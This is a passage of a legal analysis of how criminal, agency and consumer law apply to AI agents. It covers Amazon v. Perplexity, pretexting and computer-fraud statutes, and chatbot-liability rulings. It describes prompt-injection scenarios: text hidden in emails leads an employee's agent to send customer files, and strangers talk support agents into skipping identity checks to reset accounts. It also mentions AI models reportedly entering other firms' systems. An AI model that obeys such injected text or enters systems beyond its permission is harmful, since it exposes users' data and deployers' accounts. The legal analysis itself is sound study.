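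The case continues in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that turns out to mean that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling will lose its main factual basis.

### Why the court held that the user had access

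The court started from *Van Buren*, which treats access as entering a computer system or part of one, and asked who had entered Amazon's. It ruled out the Assistant because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, and it considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the definition the court cited. That definition comes from the federal firearms chapter, but the general definitions for federal statutes are much the same.

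If the Assistant is a tool, the court still had to decide who was using it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant, and the definition of "whoever" includes companies.

The court decided that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, mainly because of how Perplexity had built the system. The user's browser requested pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The court relied for this on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and others. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers told the Assistant where to go, so the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's computers. EFF took this to mean that Perplexity lacked enough control over the Assistant. Perplexity had also argued that any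 intent to enter password-protected pages was the user's, but the court did not need to decide whose intent counted once it had found that Perplexity did not access the computers.

The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon had brought a civil claim, because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. The judges worried that if Perplexity was trespassing, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping it. They doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with a new kind of browser.

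The California claim also failed, although the CDAFA is broader, covering anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the court again found that the user was the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Chesney had relied on. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Facebook users gave Power permission to use their accounts, and Power caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing to access Facebook after the letter, despite its users' consent. The court compared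 Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission does not entitle him to return after the ban.

Tung's remark about the key suggests that he saw the resemblance. But the *Amazon* opinion distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out, Power's own systems also caused messages to be sent on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's instructions went through the customer's computer.

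*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court decision, helped Perplexity more. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The judge held that the extension did not access Meta's servers because it was not actively communicating with them. The Assistant did more than collect data, so the Ninth Circuit did not treat *BrandTotal* as an exact match either. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the decisive similarity was that neither BrandTotal's nor Perplexity's servers contacted the website's servers.

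The distinction based on where the browser runs is workable but somewhat arbitrary. A shopper who asks an agent to buy batteries does not know or care whether the browser is running on her laptop or in the company's data centre, yet the company may be liable only if it is running in the data centre.

### What the court left open

The court's ruling covers only access under these two statutes, on a preliminary record. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Negligence claims against deployers are therefore unaffected.

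The ruling also does not cover agents that run on a company's own servers. The law firm Shumaker expects that a court might also decide differently if the company held the login details or if the agent acted without a specific instruction from the user. Amazon's next dispute may test some of these limits. In September, it blocked Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, which Amazon said appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that shared details went into secure storage, where Muse could use them but not see them.

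Websites can still enforce their terms of service, according to a footnote in *Amazon*. When Amazon blocked Muse's users, the message they saw cited its Conditions of Use. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims are weak. In hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ at the preliminary stage, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. However, the user whose agent is misdirected has agreed to the website's terms, while the manipulator may not have.

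### Whether the manipulator accesses the computer

*Amazon* might leave nobody guilty if applied literally to the employee's email agent. The agent opened the customer files with the employee's login, but she was allowed to open them and never meant to send them to a stranger. The stranger meant for the agent to send them, but none of his equipment contacted her employer's computers. His lawyer would argue that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant far more closely than a single email could, guiding it from page to page, and that this still was not access under *Amazon*.

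That reading takes the ruling too far, because the customer in *Amazon* both chose the task and owned the computer that contacted the website, so the court did not have to decide which fact mattered more. In an indirect injection, one person chooses the task and another owns the computer. Perplexity's instructions carried out the customer's request, but the stranger's text replaces the employee's request with the stranger's own. If the agent is a tool, it makes sense to call it the stranger's tool while it follows his instructions.

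*United States v. Morris* supports this view. Many of Morris's victims received his program from another victim's computer rather than his own, but the court still upheld his conviction. A defence lawyer could reply that Morris wrote the program, whereas the stranger only sent words to someone else's program.

Copyright law has faced a similar problem with automated copying. The legal blog internetcases compared *Amazon* with the case of Aereo, a television service whose customers pressed the button that started each transmission. Aereo could not shift responsibility to its customers because it had designed its whole system around the act that made it liable. The same reasoning applies to the stranger's text, whose only purpose is to open the employer's files for him, but not to the employee's general-purpose agent, which has many innocent uses.

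Prosecutors can also avoid this argument by relying on 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). Under that section, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself, if the act would be a federal offence when performed directly by him or another person. According to the official note to the 1948 revision, the section covers someone who works through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". It should therefore make no difference whether a court sees an AI agent as more like a deceived person or more like a tool.

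To apply § 2(b), a court would ask whether the stranger would commit an offence by opening the customer files himself with the employee's login. He would, because that would be unauthorized access, much as it was when Brian Rich used the login he had bought. Causing the agent to open the files would then be an offence too. This answers Khanna's objection that the agent has permission and the manipulator never passes through a gate. The employee's permission covers her agent when it works for her, but under § 2(b) the court also judges the act as if the stranger had performed it, and he had no permission.

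The prosecutor must still prove that the person who persuaded the agent acted willfully, which in criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A thief who hides text in an email to obtain customer records easily meets that standard. He need not know whose records they are, just as Morris did not pick each computer his program entered. Someone who puts odd instructions on a web page to see how agents react, expecting at most a silly answer, may not meet the standard.

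Lenity is also a weaker defence here than it was for Perplexity. The judges in *Amazon* feared that a broad reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution, but convicting a stranger who misled an employee's agent does not expose the employee. They also described the CFAA's purpose as preventing intentional intrusion into other people's computers, and the stranger intended such an intrusion. But because there is so little case law on AI agents, a court could still refuse to extend § 2(b) from deceived people and simple instruments to software that interprets what it reads.

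Section 2(b) is a rule of criminal law, so a victim suing under the CFAA probably cannot rely on it. California's statute may serve the victim better because it expressly covers causing access and allows private claims. The *Amazon* ruling even helps, since the court looked for the person who caused the access, who was the shopper in that case but is the stranger in an injection.

Identifying who accessed the computer is easier when a manipulator writes directly to a company's support agent, as in the Instagram takeovers. His own browser contacts the company's servers. The agent is a tool and so cannot be the offender, and the company can hardly be guilty of unauthorized access to its own computers. The manipulator would therefore struggle to argue that only the agent accessed the servers. The prosecutor must still prove that the manipulator reached something closed to him.

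### Whether the user or the deployer is exposed

On the contact theory, the user is the person who accesses the computer, so she must rely on the intent requirement to avoid liability. An employee who asks an agent to answer her email does not intend it to open files for a stranger. Carelessness about what the agent might read is not enough for the CFAA's access offences, and § 2(b) requires willfulness as well.

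A user who knowingly sends an agent to a site that forbids agents has less protection. Commenting on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the CFAA. Such a claim would be hard to win if the user entered only her own account, because she is allowed into that part of the system and *Van Buren* makes her purpose irrelevant. A breach of contract claim would be more likely to succeed.

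A deployer that runs an agent on its own servers is in a different position. Suppose a retailer's agent has a login to a supplier's ordering system, and a stranger's text leads it to open the supplier's confidential price files. The retailer's computers have contacted the supplier's, as Power's contacted Facebook's, and the statute's "whoever" includes companies. But a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and nobody at the retailer wanted this. If the agent is only a tool, it has no intent of its own to attribute to the retailer. This suggests that the answer to Hinderaker's question is no, at least for this statute.

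The same gap can arise when no one manipulates the agent. In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other firms' systems. An offence under § 1030(a)(2) would be hard to establish unless someone at those companies intended the entries or a court treated a model's apparent purpose as the company's own.

The retailer's defence weakens once it learns what its agent is doing. If the supplier writes to withdraw permission and the retailer keeps sending the agent to the ordering system, the later visits are intentional and *Power Ventures* applies, regardless of what first misled the agent. A retailer that tries to keep the agent out of the system but fails has a stronger defence, because it no longer intends any visit.

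## Whether a machine can be deceived or can consent

If an AI agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon*, it is unclear whether anyone can lie to it or get permission from it. Deception and consent both matter in criminal law. Fraud has traditionally required a victim who believed something false. Theft requires a taking without the owner's consent, and some computer misuse laws excuse access the owner consented to. Courts faced these questions long before language models existed, first with vending machines and then with cash machines.

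Deception and consent are separate questions. A court can hold that a bank never agreed to what its cash machine did, and also that nobody deceived the machine. The person who manipulated it would then be guilty of theft but not fraud.

### When a machine's compliance counts as consent

In *R v Hands* (1887), the prisoners put worthless metal into a box that released a cigarette in return for a penny. In a passage reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Defrauding a Robot Circa 1887* (2015), Lord Coleridge said he thought this was clearly larceny, the common law name for theft. The box worked as designed, but its owner was offering cigarettes only for pennies.

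The High Court of Australia reasoned similarly about a bank in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). Kennison had closed his account but kept the card, and he used it to draw $200 from a cash machine, according to StudentVIP's *Criminal Law and Procedure Exam Notes*. The machine was offline and could not check whether the account still existed, so it paid anyone whose card and PIN matched. Kennison argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to pay in those circumstances.

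The court upheld his conviction for larceny. The judges thought it unrealistic to infer that a bank would agree to pay someone who had no account, and programming that made a fraud easier was not agreement to the fraud. Nobody with the bank's authority had approved the withdrawal. The machine could not consent for the bank, and no legal principle required the court to treat it as a person who could.

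These facts resemble Meta's account of the Instagram takeovers, in which software failed to catch a mismatch that it should have caught. Under the reasoning in *Kennison*, Meta did not consent to the resets just because its system sent the links.

Unlike that cash machine, an AI agent weighs what people tell it, and a deployer may have chosen it for that reason. This weakens the court's point about the machine, since a company that lets software make a decision can hardly say that the software's decisions never count as its own. But the point about the bank's wishes still applies, because no company wants its agent, however sophisticated, to give one customer's account to another person.

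A defence lawyer might say that the agent is more like a bank teller than a cash machine. Alex Steel wrote in the Criminal Law Journal (2011) that misusing a cash machine can be both theft and fraud in Australia, while similar dealings with a human teller are generally not criminal. A teller has authority to pay out money, so the bank has usually agreed to a payment even if the teller made it by mistake. In *R v Potisk*, a teller applied the wrong exchange rate to a customer's traveller's cheques, and the customer was not guilty of larceny for keeping the extra money.

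However, the comparison with a teller does not help an impostor. In *Ilich v R* (1987), the High Court recognised that some mistakes are so fundamental that they prevent ownership from passing, including a mistake about who is receiving the property. In *Theofel*, the court treated consent obtained by deceit in much the same way. Whether a court compares the agent to a cash machine or to a teller, the deployer has not consented to a stranger taking the account holder's place.

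The choice matters when the agent deals with the right person but gives too much. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to use its judgment in offering goodwill refunds of up to $100, and a customer exaggerates a complaint to get $80. The retailer has agreed to whatever the agent decides within that limit, so theft is the wrong charge, though the exaggeration may be fraud. If the customer talks the agent into refunding $5,000, the retailer has not agreed to the refund, and *Kennison* applies more naturally.

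*Kennison* involved banknotes, which are tangible. Theft at common law requires taking a tangible object, and the High Court had held in *Croton v R* (1967) that a bank balance is not one. AI agents release data and move balances, so *Kennison* is useful mainly for what it decided about consent.

### When a lie to a machine is fraud

English courts had more difficulty with deception. *Davies v Flackett* (1973) was usually cited for the proposition that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. The point still mattered in 2004, when a man awaiting extradition to Germany on suspicion of deception disputed whether there was enough evidence of a deception offence under English law.

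*Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, explained the resulting gap. A person who obtained goods by giving a machine false information was normally guilty of theft. But a service is not property, so a person who used someone else's card details to pay an internet provider on its website might have committed no offence.

The Law Commission recommended a separate offence of dishonestly obtaining services without paying, which Parliament enacted, because it did not want to declare that machines can be deceived. It compared a person who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine with one who opens the machine with a screwdriver. Both steal the contents, and the Commission thought it absurd to distinguish between them because only the first could be said to misrepresent anything.

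Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to gain by it or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation to any "system or device" designed to handle communications, with or without human involvement. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the main purpose of this provision was to cover statements to machines that respond without human involvement, such as entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal.

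An AI agent easily fits that wording, and the agent need not have believed the statement. Section 2 depends on what the defendant said and intended, whereas the old offences depended on the lie's effect on somebody's mind. The intended gain or loss need not happen, so a stranger who falsely tells an AI support agent that he owns an account has committed the offence even if the agent refuses him.

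Someone who only asks for a reset has not expressly said that he owns the account, but a representation can be implied. In the notes' example, a person who hands over a credit card represents that he may use it. A request to change the email address on an account similarly implies a right to change it. It is harder to find a representation in a bare command hidden in a web page, unless the text is made to look as if it comes from the user or the deployer.

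The Act's main limit is its definition of gain and loss, which covers only money or other property. The hackers who took short Instagram names to sell them would meet that condition, but a jealous former partner who only wanted to read private messages probably would not. Theft would not cover the messages either, because English law does not treat confidential information as property. In *Absolom*, a case cited by the Law Commission, a man who obtained an oil company's unique geological findings, worth at least £50,000, was acquitted of theft for that reason.

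New South Wales chose the solution that the Law Commission rejected. The *Crimes (Computers and Forgery) Amendment Act 1989* widened "deception" to include causing a computer to make a response that the person was not authorized to cause. This test avoids any inquiry into the machine's mind, but it depends entirely on authorization.

In *Moore v R* (2016), Luke Moore discovered that his bank would let him overdraw his account almost without limit, and he spent about $2 million. Gregoire and Nedim recount that the bank charged him a $9 fee for each of 50 overdrawn payments and a high rate of interest on the debt. An appeal court acquitted him because the bank's terms allowed the withdrawals, according to Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of 2 million*. He had therefore caused no unauthorized response. A deployer that gives its agent broad discretion, or publishes generous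 terms, may likewise have authorized what it later complains about. An impostor could not use this defence, because he is not the customer to whom the terms apply.

### Computer fraud in Germany

German law had the same gap as English law, and the German legislature filled it 20 years earlier. Ordinary fraud under § 263 of the Criminal Code (the *Strafgesetzbuch*, or StGB) requires the offender to deceive a person, who forms a mistaken belief and because of it disposes of property at a loss. If a computer approves the payment, no person forms that belief, so § 263 does not apply. Judges could not extend it to cover such cases, because the German constitution forbids them to extend a criminal offence by analogy.

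In 1986 the legislature therefore added § 263a, computer fraud. Instead of deceiving a person, the offender must influence the result of a data processing operation and so damage someone's property, intending an unlawful financial benefit. The offender can do this by programming incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authorization or otherwise influencing the process without authorization. The maximum sentence is normally five years, as for ordinary fraud.

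A stranger who obtains a transfer by falsely telling a bank's AI agent that he is the customer seems to have used incorrect data under § 263a of the German Criminal Code. If a bank employee reviews and approves the request, the stranger has instead deceived a person, and § 263 applies. It would be odd if his liability depended on whether the agent or the employee handled the request, and the two sections together prevent that.

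German courts decide whether someone used data "without authorization" by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a person. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that this person should be imagined as a clerk who considers only what the computer checks. The case involved a customer who used his own card to withdraw money he could not repay. Because the computer did not check whether he could repay, he was not guilty of computer fraud.

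That test was workable for a cash machine, which checks only a few things. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might take into account, so a court would have to decide whether to look at the deployer's instructions or at what the agent considered in the particular conversation. The instructions seem the better guide because they can be known beforehand and are the same for every customer.

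### Access offences in the United Kingdom

Section 263a of the German Criminal Code protects only property, and the UK fraud offence similarly requires an intended gain or loss of property. If a manipulator wants private records instead, prosecutors in either country need to charge an offence of unauthorized access.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the broadest of the access laws compared here. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Section 17(5) defines access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control it and lacks consent from "any person who is so entitled".

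This wording avoids most of the difficulties under the CFAA. The prosecutor need not identify a gate, so it makes little difference whether the agent broke a rule, had no rule or relied on a check that never ran. Typing a message to an agent causes a computer to perform a function, and so does sending an email that an agent will process. A manipulator therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that only the employee's computer opened the files. Since intended access is enough, the offence is complete even if the agent refuses.

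The manipulator's remaining argument is consent. An AI agent is not a "person", so its agreement does not count by itself, and the manipulator would have to argue that the deployer consented through it. The High Court considered a similar claim in 2006 from a teenager who had flooded his former employer with emails. He argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The judges accepted this in general but held that the consent had limits, which they tested by asking what the company would have said if he had requested permission first. Under the same test, any deployer would refuse a stranger permission to open a customer's account.

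In a case about an American Express employee who looked up accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords had also held that permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same kind. A registered Instagram user's permission to see his own account therefore does not authorize him to see anyone else's.

The main protection for innocent people is that the offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized. A widow who believes the company has agreed to open her husband's account lacks that knowledge, so she commits no offence under section 1.

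Critics have long argued that such a broad offence endangers security researchers, whose good motives are no defence. In 2023, the Home Office consulted on new powers to seize internet domains, preserve data and act against people who hold stolen data. In December 2025, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers. Neither the proposed powers nor a researchers' defence would affect a manipulator who takes over accounts for himself, but a defence could matter a lot to someone who tests whether a support agent will release a stranger's records.

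### The security measure in European and German law

European Union law has a narrower starting point. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system "without right" when it is committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. The Directive does not define a security measure. Under its recitals, a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, so a notice asking that only genuine owners use the chat would not be enough.

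Suppose an agent's instructions require proof of identity and a stranger persuades it to skip the check. A prosecutor can argue that the check was a security measure and that the stranger infringed it. If nobody told the agent to check, the stranger infringed nothing in the conversation, and the prosecutor must rely on the account's password as the security measure. The Meta incident is the hardest to classify. Meta had written a check, but it is awkward to say that the hackers infringed it when it never ran and they may not have known about it.

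The Directive sets only a minimum, however, and prosecutors charge offences under national law. France, for example, punishes fraudulent access to a data processing system without requiring that the offender overcome any security measure.

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code (StGB) punishes a person who, without authorization, obtains access to data that are not intended for him and are specially secured against unauthorized access, but only if he does so "by overcoming the access protection". The maximum sentence is three years. The legislature wanted to exclude protections that anyone could get past without appreciable effort, so the defence can argue that making one polite request takes no effort.

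German courts have not given much weight to how easily a defendant gained access. In January 2024, a local court in Jülich fined an IT consultant €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in its software. The password was poorly hidden, but it still protected the data. On that approach, a written instruction telling an AI agent to verify identity still counts as protection even if someone can talk the agent into ignoring it.

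The harder question is whether talking to an agent "overcomes" protection or merely persuades the data's keeper to remove it. If the agent sends a reset link and the stranger sets a new password, he has disabled the protection that kept him out, which seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "overcoming". If the agent reads out the records because it had no instruction to check, he has not overcome any protection. The case where the agent had that instruction but abandoned it falls between these two, and a German court, bound by the ban on analogy, may acquit where an English court would convict.

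Section 202a of the German Criminal Code does not punish attempts, so a reset that failed because the account had a second login step would not be an offence under it. Section 1 of the UK Computer Misuse Act, however, would cover the request itself. If a hijacker changes the owner's password, a German prosecutor could also turn to section 303a, which punishes unlawful alteration of data and does not mention security.

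### False pretences in the United States

Two American statutes deal specifically with pretexting, the practice of lying to obtain someone else's records. Congress banned pretexting for bank records in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It passed a law on phone records in late 2006, after news that investigators working for Hewlett-Packard had impersonated directors and journalists to get their records. Congress wrote both laws on the assumption that the liar would be talking to a person.

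| | Bank customer information, 15 U.S.C. § 6821 | Phone records, 18 U.S.C. § 1039 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the company's side | To an "officer, employee, or agent" | To an "employee" |
| False statement to the customer | Covered | Covered |
| False document | Given to an officer, employee or agent | Given to the company |
| Entering the account | No separate clause | Via the internet, or by violating the CFAA, without the customer's prior authorization |
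| Maximum prison term for the basic offence | 5 years | 10 years |

An AI agent is not an employee, so the phone law's clause on false statements does not cover a lie told only to software. The bank law includes the word "agent", but in a 1999 statute, beside "officer" and "employee", the word most naturally means a person or firm that acts for the bank. The software industry's later use of the word for its products does not change what Congress enacted, and the rule of lenity would favour the narrower meaning.

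The word "agent" could still matter if an outside firm runs the software. That firm may itself be the bank's agent, and a prosecutor could argue that a false statement typed into its system is made to the firm, just as a letter to a company is a statement to the company even if a machine opens the envelope. The same argument fails under the phone law's first clause, because a contractor is not an employee. If the bank runs the software itself, the prosecutor would have to argue that a message to the system is a message to the employees responsible for it, which is hard to argue if none of them ever saw the message.

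The phone law's other clauses compensate for its narrower wording. A person who gives the company a forged authorization violates the law whether an employee or software reads the document. So does someone who obtains phone records by entering a customer's online account without the customer's permission, as in a takeover through a reset link. A gap remains when a stranger calls an automated voice agent, claims to be the customer and hears the records read out, because he has lied to no employee, supplied no document and perhaps entered no account via the internet. The gap is wider under the bank law because every clause about the bank's side names the same three kinds of recipient.

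Prosecutors can often use the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, instead. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretenses using interstate communications, and does not specify who must be lied to. Berris described it as an alternative for electronic fraud that involves no unauthorized access. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

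The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that a prosecutor must prove the lie was material, meaning capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at, but need not prove that the victim relied on it. A false claim of identity clearly can influence an agent that decides whether to send a refund. The victim is the deployer or account holder, so the prosecutor does not need to show that the software believed anything.

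Juries may find this less straightforward. Federal prosecutors in New York accused two brothers of wire fraud for taking about $25 million in cryptocurrency by misleading other traders' automated programs. The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jurors could not agree. The defendants said they had outwitted competitors in a market with few rules. An account thief has no comparable argument, since he is not competing with the account holder.

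Wire fraud also requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, and a prosecutor could argue the same about a bank's customer records. The argument is weaker for private messages, which have little commercial value to the company that stores them. The wire fraud statute and the two pretexting laws may therefore not cover a stranger who lies to an agent only to read someone's messages, which would leave the prosecutor with the CFAA and the Stored Communications Act.

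## When a deployer is bound by what its agent grants

A manipulator may talk an AI agent into promising a discount, approving a refund or placing an order. Whether the deployer has to honour the grant is a question of civil law, separate from whether the manipulator committed a crime. The answer may be different for the manipulator than for an innocent outsider who relied on the grant. When an employee makes the grant, the answer comes mainly from agency law, but an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

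### Actual and apparent authority

American judges often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an unofficial summary of court-made law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to do it. Under § 2.03, a person has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the person has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct.

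Suppose a shop puts a clerk behind a desk marked "Refunds" but privately tells her not to pay out more than $100. If she refunds $150, she has no actual authority for the last $50. The shop must still honour the refund if the customer did not know about the limit, because the desk and the sign made her look authorized.

An outsider who claims apparent authority must show that the principal created an appearance of authority and that the outsider reasonably believed it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.6 Apparent Agency*, also requires that the outsider relied on that appearance to their detriment. Under the instruction, the supposed agent's own acts are never enough to establish apparent agency.

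*CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott discusses in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, shows how much the principal's conduct matters. A man with a recoveryexpress.com email address bought old railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express had given him the address, but the court held that this did not make him look authorized to buy railcars for the company. The court reasoned that otherwise any night watchman with a company email address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

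In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's revenue. He hired them on the usual unconditional terms instead. The company had to honour those terms because it had given him the job of hiring singers, and they had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

If a company advertises that its support assistant can issue refunds, the assistant resembles the agent in *Kidd*. A chatbot offered only to answer questions is closer to the email address in *CSX*, and a customer has less reason to think it can give away the company's money.

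### Why an AI agent is a tool in law

Under a comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law. The comment treats programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), explained that an agent must be a person, including a company, that can hold rights and owe obligations. She compared a program that makes contracts to a typewriter or a fax machine. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit likewise called Perplexity's Assistant a tool.

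The deployer is still responsible for what the software does. A court can treat the software's output as the deployer's own act, just as a letter is the act of the company that sends it. DeMott added that the same is true of a malfunction, even one nobody could have anticipated. The deployer cannot avoid responsibility by comparing its software to an employee who goes off on a venture of his own.

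Attribution can be harsher on the deployer than agency law. The defence that an employee had neither actual nor apparent authority isn't available for a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. If an AI agent's message counts as the company's own, the company needs another reason not to honour it, such as fraud or mistake. A court might instead reason by analogy with agency and ask what an employee in the same position would have appeared authorized to do.

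Software can make contracts under US legislation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review. Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knows about it, and an electronic agent can also form one with an individual. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

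Neither statute decides whether a manipulated grant meets that condition. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts acts done through an electronic agent as the person's own. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent would work within preset limits. They foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

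Section 9 also helps an account holder. If a manipulator orders goods through her hijacked account, the order binds her only if it was her act. The retailer may try to prove this by showing that its login procedure works, but the procedure is poor evidence of who placed the order if strangers can gain access through persuasion.

Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. A company whose own software made the mistake has no matching right and has to rely on its contract with the customer and the general law of mistake.

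### When a chatbot's statement is false

The best-known chatbot case is about a false statement, not a binding promise. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that a traveller who had already flown could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the application.

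In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. Air Canada had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and it awarded $650.88 in damages.

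The tribunal compensated the customer for a misstatement and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the chatbot as having authorized a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, which blurs the difference between a misstatement and a binding grant. Compensation for a misstatement is meant to put the customer where they would have been without it, while a binding grant entitles them to what the company promised.

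In *Moffatt*, the two measures came to much the same amount, since the tribunal awarded the difference between the fares, but they can differ widely. Suppose a retailer's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she is due a $5,000 refund, and she spends $20 on postage to claim it. The retailer owes her $5,000 if the promise binds it, but at most $20 if it has only made a careless misstatement.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, also held a company responsible for its chatbot. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors, had a chatbot that called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed the specialist training. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

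Aesthetify had never made the claim elsewhere on its website, and it said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material. The court held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify had shown that it had enough control over the chatbot by easily having it corrected after the complaint. The court ordered the company not to repeat the claims and to pay €260 for the organisation's warning letter. The decision was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

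The consumer organisation had asked neutral questions. The court expressly left open whether a company would also be responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, so the ruling gives little support to someone who manipulates a chatbot. DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German cases may point towards effectively strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for chatbot statements. That overstates *Moffatt*, since the tribunal found Air Canada careless, although it required little evidence.

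### When a chatbot makes a promise

A Chinese case concerned a chatbot's promise to pay a user. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it information from the university's website, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

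The court rejected the claim. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, reports its reasons. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be a company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to convey its own intention and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Ordinary expectations and business practice gave Liang no reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. Sixth Tone also reported the court's finding that the developer had not authorized the system to express its intentions.

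The court also rejected Liang's claim for the misinformation itself. The company had displayed prominent warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy, and Liang had not proved any loss. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026) noted in February that the judgment was not public, so its exact wording is uncertain.

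*Moffatt* and the Hangzhou ruling can be reconciled by looking at what each chatbot was used for. Air Canada used its chatbot to explain its own fares to its own customers, while Liang's chatbot answered questions on any subject and was not meant to pay compensation. A retailer that gives an AI agent the power to issue refunds has used the software to convey its intentions, and customers have good reason to rely on what the agent grants. Most of the Hangzhou court's reasons would not apply in that case.

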